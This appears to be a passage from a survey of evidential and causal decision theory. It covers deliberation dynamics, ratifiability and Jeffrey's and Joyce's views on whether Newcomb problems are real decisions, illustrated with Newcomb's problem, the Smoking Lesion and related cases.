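Deliberation has two stable endpoints. Tomas becomes certain of taking both boxes only if he starts out more than 99.97% sure that he will. From almost any other starting point, he ends up 99.97% sure that he will take one box, and if his confidence shifts slightly, it returns to that level. He still isn't quite settled, because the two acts now have the same value, and in Skyrms's words he is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". EDT arguably permits either act at this point, but CDT still forbids taking one box.

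The model can stall in the Smoking Lesion too. Suppose Susan doesn't know about her desire beforehand and has to learn about herself by deliberating. Let $p$ now be her probability of smoking, and let $d = 1.536p(1-p)$ be the difference that smoking makes to her probability of cancer. This formula is again only an illustration. The constant 1.536 makes the gap 0.384 when she is undecided ($p = 0.5$), as in the original figures. EDT is indifferent when the gap is 0.1, at $p$ of about 0.07 or 0.93. If Susan starts anywhere between these values, she drifts down to a 7% probability of smoking and stays there.

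If she notices the desire first, $d$ is zero from the start, so smoking is always 10 points ahead and $p$ rises to 1. The tickle defence therefore works much better when the tickle comes before deliberation, which is a reason to think Ahmed is right to treat the medical cases and Newcomb's problem differently.

### Eells's reply to Skyrms

Eells answered Skyrms in 1984. He kept the shrinking gap but gave up the law of motion, and added that agents can feel an urgency to act. Someone who wants to reach a decision will avoid staying undecided late in deliberation. Eells argued that with this addition an evidentialist ends up taking both boxes.

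Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates isn't part of her preferences as EDT represents them. In his view, Eells has therefore described a new decision theory that includes parts of EDT, when the aim was to show that EDT itself agrees with CDT. He also says it is unclear why urgency should lead someone to take two boxes rather than one. This seems a serious problem in the illustration above, because a man who is 99.97% sure that he will take one box would most naturally do so if he suddenly had to hurry.

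### Letting the evidence fade

Huttegger's own model keeps the law of motion but changes the assumption about the gap. Skyrms had tied the end of deliberation to certainty about the act, but a person might learn everything she can about herself and still be undecided. In Skyrms's stalled state, Tomas's choice is still slight evidence about the box, so he hasn't learned everything that Eells supposed he would.

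In the new model, the two conditional probabilities of the million move towards each other during deliberation, whatever the current value of $p$, and stay equal once they meet. Huttegger calls this the independence dynamics. It continues even when the two acts have the same value, the point at which deliberation stopped in Skyrms's model.

As a simple example, suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection. At first EDT favours one box, and Tomas becomes more confident that he will take only one. After ten rounds the gap is about 0.0008, which is below 0.001, so EDT now favours both boxes and $p$ starts to rise. Since the correlation never comes back, $p$ keeps rising towards 1. Susan would need only two rounds, because halving 0.384 twice brings it below 0.1. Self-knowledge has to shrink the gap much further in Newcomb's problem because the sure gain is so small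 compared with the million.

Tomas's final belief about the million depends on further details. In the simplest version of the model, he ends up giving it even odds, which Huttegger regards as an artefact of making the two conditional probabilities add up to 1. Without that restriction, Tomas still ends up certain that he will take both boxes, and on one way of filling in the details he is also certain that the opaque box is empty.

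Huttegger argues that Tomas has no good reason to stop deliberating when the two acts look equally good, because his choice is still correlated with the contents of the box and more thought might be informative. The stopping point would also be fragile, because if the correlation weakened any further, taking both boxes would look better and he would start deliberating again.

This seems a better model of Eells's idea than Skyrms's was. But it leads to taking two boxes because it assumes that reflection weakens the evidence your choice gives about the prediction, and an agent who accepts Neal's condition (k) will reject that assumption. Huttegger accepts that reflection won't always have this effect. If you believe that the predictor knows more about how you decide than you do, your choice may remain good evidence even after reflection, and you may end up taking one box.

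His result therefore applies to agents who believe that only their reasons determine their choice, or, in his terms, that they act with integrity. He considers this the most natural setting for decision theory. An agent without this belief has to see herself partly as an outside observer would, which he points out is uncomfortable for followers of CDT too. They still take both boxes, but without believing that their own beliefs and desires fully determine what they do.

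It is harder to accept that these agents are a special case to set aside. No alien force interferes with Ahmed's Alice. She can't foresee how her own reasoning will turn out, but that is ordinary for someone who hasn't finished reasoning. She still has to choose, and EDT and CDT give different advice to agents like her.

### Perfect predictors and other problems

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, proved a more general negative result about models in which the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously as the agent deliberates. No coherent model of this kind brings EDT's and CDT's values together from every coherent starting point. "Coherent" here means that nobody can use the agent's changing probabilities to sell her a set of bets on which she is bound to lose.

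In his proof, a demon rewards the agent for doing what he predicted, and she believes he is infallible. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem if Tomas is certain that the predictor never errs. He would then give away a bet that pays a dollar if the prediction is wrong. If deliberation later led him to give an error some positive probability, he would buy the bet back, and so lose money whatever happened. To avoid this, he must go on believing that the million is there if he takes one box and absent if he takes both. The gap stays at 1, and EDT still recommends taking one box. So reflection can coherently weaken the evidence only if Tomas has some doubt about the predictor to begin with.

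Skyrms also considers an agent who knows herself well enough to be sure that she will choose the act with the best expected effects. She must therefore be sure from the start that she will take both boxes. Taking one box then has probability zero, so EDT has no well-defined value for it and can't disagree with CDT. This doesn't help Eells much, because the agent's certainty comes from knowing that she follows CDT.

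Even where Huttegger's model does lead to two boxes, EDT and CDT don't agree on every problem. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost, and Death, who is a reliable predictor, will be waiting in the city he predicts she will choose. As soon as she leans towards one city, CDT favours the other. A more sophisticated version of CDT recommends fleeing with a probability slightly below one half, using a chance device if she has one.

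Suppose survival adds 10 to Tereza's utility and fleeing subtracts 1. Khan shows that EDT's recommendation then depends on the sum of two probabilities, her probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and her probability that he is there given that she flees. EDT favours staying if the sum is more than 0.9 and fleeing if it is less. If deliberation moves the two probabilities towards each other by equal amounts, their sum never changes, so Tereza ends up certain that she will do whatever EDT favoured at the start. For instance, if Death is right 99% of the time in both cities, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and she stays. To reach the sophisticated causalist's answer, she would have to start at exactly the right point, or the two probabilities would have to change in a particular way. Newcomb's problem is easier because EDT's preference there depends on the difference between the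 two probabilities, and reflection is supposed to remove that difference.

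## Jeffrey and Joyce on whether Newcomb problems are real decisions

Neither Eells's argument nor Huttegger's model covers people who think their choice will still be evidence about the past however long they reflect. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, came to believe that such people aren't really making a decision. In the 1980s he had accepted that Newcomb's problem is a decision and that one should take both boxes, and he had tried to make EDT give the same answer without mentioning causes.

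In his first attempt, in 1981, Jeffrey had the agent act on the probabilities she holds at the end of deliberation. Susan may begin by thinking that smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, but if she no longer thinks so by the end, EDT permits her to smoke. Eells gave a reason to expect this change, but it may not happen. Skyrms's Tomas, for example, stalls while his choice is still slight evidence about the box.

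### Ratifiable acts

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey proposed choosing only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided to perform it. Skyrms gives a formal version. Let $U(B \mid A)$ be the causal value of act $B$, using the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she was going to perform $A$:

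$$U(B \mid A) = P(S_1 \mid A)\,D(B \,\&\, S_1) + P(S_2 \mid A)\,D(B \,\&\, S_2)$$

$A$ is ratifiable if $U(A \mid A)$ is at least as high as $U(B \mid A)$ for every alternative $B$. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Tomas's figures in dollars are:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing he has decided on one box | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Supposing he has decided on both | 100,000 | 101,000 |

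In both rows, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it is the only ratifiable act. EDT favours one box because it compares the 900,000 in the first row with the 101,000 in the second. Abstaining is not ratifiable for Susan either, because once she has decided to abstain, her probability of cancer is 0.308, and at that probability smoking scores −20.8 and abstaining −30.8.

But the test relies on a causal judgement. Each row uses a single probability of the million for both acts, which makes sense only because taking the second box doesn't remove the money. Suppose the student who thought studying was wasted effort would pass with probability 0.9 if he studied and 0.3 if he didn't, that passing is worth 100 and that studying costs 10. If he has decided to study and treats "I will pass" as the state, both acts get a 0.9 probability of passing. Studying then scores 80 and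 not studying scores 90, so studying isn't ratifiable. As with CDT, he needs states that studying doesn't affect, and Skyrms points out that once an agent has identified them, it is simplest to use CDT directly.

Jeffrey's wording can also be read as separating deciding from doing. If the student decides to study and then doesn't, his chance of passing falls, so the test correctly favours studying. If Tomas decides on one box and then takes both, the million is probably still there, provided that the predictor forecasts decisions, so the test still rules out taking one box, apparently without any causal judgement. But the test can fail for van Fraassen's two prisoners, whose mistakes in carrying out their decisions are correlated. If a prisoner has decided to keep quiet, informing by mistake would be evidence that the other had informed too. Keeping quiet can then pass the test, even though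 informing is better for him whatever the other does. Skyrms notes that Jeffrey himself reported a version of this case in 1983.

James Joyce argued in 2007 that valid ratifiability arguments presuppose causal decision theory. The Prisoner's Dilemma supports his claim, because the ratifiability test gives the wrong answer unless one holds the other prisoner's act fixed, and the reason for holding it fixed is causal.

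Some decisions have no ratifiable option. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) discusses Murder Lesion, a case from Andy Egan. Shooting King Alfred would help your country, but only if you hit him. Three people in ten have a lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. Of these, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. If you have decided to shoot, you are 75% likely to have the lesion, so shooting is worth −5 and you would rather refrain. If you have decided to refrain, you are only 12.5% likely to have it, so shooting is worth 7.5 and you would rather shoot.

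Joyce doesn't think this refutes CDT. He argues that you should keep deliberating, treating your own inclinations as evidence, until the two acts look equally good, and that you may then do either.

### Jeffrey's last position

Jeffrey admitted in *Decision* that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". In later work, starting in 1993 and including a 2004 book, he argued that Newcomb problems aren't decisions.

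His reason concerns which probabilities change as an agent makes up her mind. The probability of each act moves towards 0 or 1, but if she sees her acts as causes, the probability of each outcome given each act stays the same. Jeffrey called this stability "rigidity" and hoped it would let him describe causal beliefs using only probabilities.

In a Newcomb problem, the agent also knows how likely people are to perform each act given each state, and Jeffrey thought this was too much information. Let $p$ and $p'$ be Susan's probabilities of having the lesion given that she smokes and given that she abstains, and let $q$ be her probability of smoking given the lesion. Together they fix the odds that she will smoke:

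$$\frac{P(\text{smoke})}{P(\text{abstain})} = \frac{q\,p'}{(1-q)\,p}$$

In the original worked example, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.74 and $p'$ is 0.26, so the odds are even. Susan can't become more than 50% sure that she will smoke unless one of these figures changes. But someone who makes a decision normally ends up almost certain of what she will do.

Jeffrey's example is a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis. The smoker thinks that a bad gene gives people a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, and that with the good gene the chances are 50% and 1%. He is 30% sure that he has the bad gene. His probability of cancer is then 0.093 if he continues and 0.025 if he quits, and EDT favours quitting by 1.8 points on Jeffrey's scale. If he became certain which gene he had, EDT would favour continuing, by 4.2 points for the bad gene and 4.96 for the good one.

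Jeffrey agrees that the smoker should prefer to continue, but denies that continuing and quitting are options. As long as the smoker believes the hypothesis, his probability of continuing must stay between 0.5 and 0.9, the chances that the two genes give him. Jeffrey says the smoker is less making up his mind than "trying to discover how it is already made up".

Jeffrey models Newcomb's problem with an urn. The chooser and the predictor each draw a ticket marked "one" or "two" from the same urn, and at first the chooser thinks every mix of tickets equally likely. Her draw then makes a difference of one third to the probability of a matching prediction. As she becomes surer that nearly all the tickets are of one kind, the difference shrinks, and once it is below 0.001, EDT favours taking both boxes. But all she has done is learn what is in the urn. Jeffrey compares Newcomb problems to M. C.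 Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs in a loop back to its start, where each step looks all right but the whole is impossible.

This is a believable account of someone who has tried to quit smoking several times and failed. It is harder to believe about the boxes, since anyone can take one or both, and Jeffrey says this is what makes the problem so bizarre.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce answered in 2007 that an agent can know all these correlations and still see herself as choosing freely. He built on the model of deliberation in Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, which he had written against the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi held that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, meaning that nobody can deliberate about an act while also giving a probability to performing it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote both of Joyce's papers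 at length. Applied to Susan, the argument is:

1. Susan sees smoking as up to her only if she thinks that her decision will settle the matter. So she gives smoking probability 1 given that she decides to smoke, and abstaining probability 1 given that she decides to abstain.
2. All her evidence about whether she will smoke is therefore evidence about what she will decide.
3. Her beliefs about her own decision are self-fulfilling. If she deliberates and becomes certain that she is deciding to smoke, then she has decided to smoke.
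4. As she becomes more confident of a decision, her confidence is itself evidence that she will make it, and this evidence outweighs what she knew beforehand.
5. While she deliberates, she may therefore ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce calls this evidential autonomy.

The statistics put Susan's probability of smoking at 0.5, but she can revise it. As smoking comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide to smoke. Becoming more confident of something because it looks better would usually be wishful thinking, but here her confidence helps bring about the decision. So she can still see herself as free despite the statistics. Joyce held that Susan's act can still indicate the lesion, so she faces a real decision and EDT gives her the wrong advice.

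Evidential autonomy covers only acts that the agent is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend entirely on her decision. Quitting doesn't meet the second condition for a smoker who knows he may decide to quit and then relapse, so Joyce's reply works better for Newcomb's boxes than for Jeffrey's own example. Joyce also says it is always a mistake to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should."

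### Is evidential autonomy true?

Liu and Price think that Joyce agrees with Levi without realising it. They start from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's method of measuring people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. This method doesn't work for an act the person is currently considering. Offering Susan 5 points if she smokes makes smoking 5 points better, so we can't learn anything from her response about how likely she thought she was to smoke. Joyce had replied that such beliefs are merely hard to measure.

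On Liu and Price's account, what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief about one's decision is what Ramsey would have called an intention. Levi denied that a deliberating agent can predict her act from prior evidence, and Joyce agrees that she needn't base her beliefs about it on such evidence. They disagree about whether to call an attitude formed without that evidence a belief. Liu and Price would go a little further than Joyce, who only permits the agent to ignore the evidence. In their view, someone who asks herself what to do looks at the reasons for and against each act, and is then no longer trying to predict her act from the evidence.

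In *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Fernandes (2016) doubts that anyone has the permission Joyce describes. She objects that a belief may be justified once you have it even if you weren't justified in forming it. For example, Carlo, a small boy, has learned that he gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him, within reason, because his mother finds out and buys it. If he came to believe that he would get a toy bear, he would be right. But he would only be guessing, because he has no more reason to believe that than to believe he will get something else. Likewise, Susan's belief that she is deciding to smoke may be well supported once she holds it, but this doesn't explain how she was entitled to adopt it against her evidence.

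Fernandes also argues that self-fulfilling beliefs are too common to explain why we feel free. In one example, Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed when her partner tells her that she will. She believes him, and her belief leads her to go. The belief is self-fulfilling, but she formed it from ordinary evidence.

Fernandes prefers accounts on which we seem free partly because we don't know what we will decide. She requires only that the agent's beliefs leave each option open. Susan meets this condition, since her statistics make smoking and abstaining equally likely. So even if Fernandes is right about evidential autonomy, Joyce may still be right that Susan faces a decision.

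### Does the act still indicate the state?

Evidential autonomy is about the probability that Susan will smoke, but EDT's advice depends on the probabilities of the lesion given that she smokes and given that she abstains. Ramsey, as Liu and Price quote him, thought one could have a degree of belief in $q$ given $p$ without any definite degree of belief in $p$. If so, Susan could give up predicting whether she will smoke and still think that smoking would indicate the lesion.

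When her probability of smoking does change, something else has to change with it. Joyce's 2009 slides describe two ways this could go. In "free" updating, the probability of each state given each act stays fixed. In "constrained" updating, the probability of each act given each state stays fixed. A third possibility is that she treats her act as independent of the lesion. Suppose that Susan, using the original figures, becomes 72% sure that she will smoke:

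| | P(lesion) | P(lesion given smoking) | P(lesion given abstaining) | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free updating | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.26 | Abstaining |
| Constrained updating | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | Smoking |
| Independence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Smoking |

Joyce's conclusion about EDT is safest with free updating, where Susan can make up her mind and her act remains just as strong a sign of the lesion. With constrained updating, she can never be more than 74% sure that she will smoke, because that is the probability of smoking for people who certainly have the lesion. This is very close to Jeffrey's complaint.

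Joyce leans towards constrained updating in Murder Lesion, though he says he has no principled argument against free updating. Constrained updating ends with a 40% probability of shooting, compared with 60% for free updating. It creates a difficulty for his reply to Jeffrey, because a person who thinks the lesion influences her choice has some reason to keep the lesion's effects fixed, and if she does, she can't become certain of either act.

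The philosopher Huw Price argued in 1993 that "free actions are treated as probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". If Price is right, smoking is no evidence of the lesion, and EDT agrees with CDT. Joyce quoted this passage and called such claims "basically right", but he went on to defend a weaker thesis, that Susan may ignore evidence about what she will do. This leaves open whether her smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

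Independence seems reasonable for Susan if she thinks that the statistics come from people who smoked because of a craving, and that her own choice isn't like theirs. This is roughly Eells's reason too. Tomas has less justification for assuming it. If the predictor's record includes people who deliberated just as he does and felt just as free, he can't dismiss it by pointing out that he is free. Fernandes makes a related criticism of Price. Even if Tamsin is free to defy a reliable prediction that she will go to bed, the prediction is no weaker as evidence.

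Price later changed his approach to such cases. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he recommends taking one box in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, but says evidentialists should side with causalists in more realistic cases. He reconciles EDT and CDT by tying causal beliefs to the evidence an agent has from her own point of view. If choosing one box is still evidence of the million from that point of view, the causal connections are strange too, and she should count her choice as helping to bring the million about. Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick.

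### What counts as a Newcomb problem

Part of the disagreement is over what the name "Newcomb problem" means. *Newcomb's Problem* (Ahmed 2018) collects essays by Joyce, Price and Liu, and others. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, notes that the contributors use the name inconsistently. Joyce lists five conditions that together ensure that EDT and CDT disagree. The first is that each possible act has a matching brain state, and you are certain that you will perform the act if and only if you were in that state earlier. The second is that you believe the prediction correlates with the brain state.

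Joyce's conditions largely settle by definition whether the act still indicates the state. If Tomas becomes 95% sure that he will take both boxes, he must also become 95% sure that he was in the matching brain state before the prediction. Someone who thinks that free choices are unpredictable doesn't face a Newcomb problem in Joyce's sense. Price and Liu argue that the choice causes the prediction, so what they call a Newcomb problem isn't one in Joyce's sense either.

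José Luis Bermúdez also counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it, but he denies that any realistic case qualifies. Gallow mentions voting as a possible example. Going to the polls is evidence that people like you are going too, though your own vote will almost certainly make no difference. Bermúdez answers that in realistic cases you can first gather all the readily available information about the state, and your act then gives you no further evidence about it. Eells used a similar argument to defend EDT, whereas Bermúdez uses it to deny that the problem arises. The argument doesn't seem to hold in general, because a voter can read every poll and still not know how people who reason as he does will decide. If voting takes him little effort, a very weak correlation is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree.

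Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news irrationally, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows it. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice in it, and some theories other than EDT recommend taking only one box without valuing good news for its own sake. Functional decision theory, for example, recommends this because the prediction depends on the chooser's decision procedure.

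Isaacs and Levinstein offer a different case. John's captors have flipped a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay a dollar to make sure any later light is red too. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, and he is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

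John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, it is lower, because this may be the second round, after a green light in the first. In that case, he may have rigged the red light himself, or it may provide little evidence once the green light is counted. Weighting each possible sighting of red by its probability gives about 0.87. EDT therefore recommends paying if he cares enough about avoiding torture, although paying has no effect on the coin. CDT and functional decision theory recommend keeping the dollar.

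Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the result depends on a disputed view about how someone who doesn't know what time it is should assign probabilities. They also accept that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they reject such requirements because such requirements sometimes forbid every available act, as in Murder Lesion.
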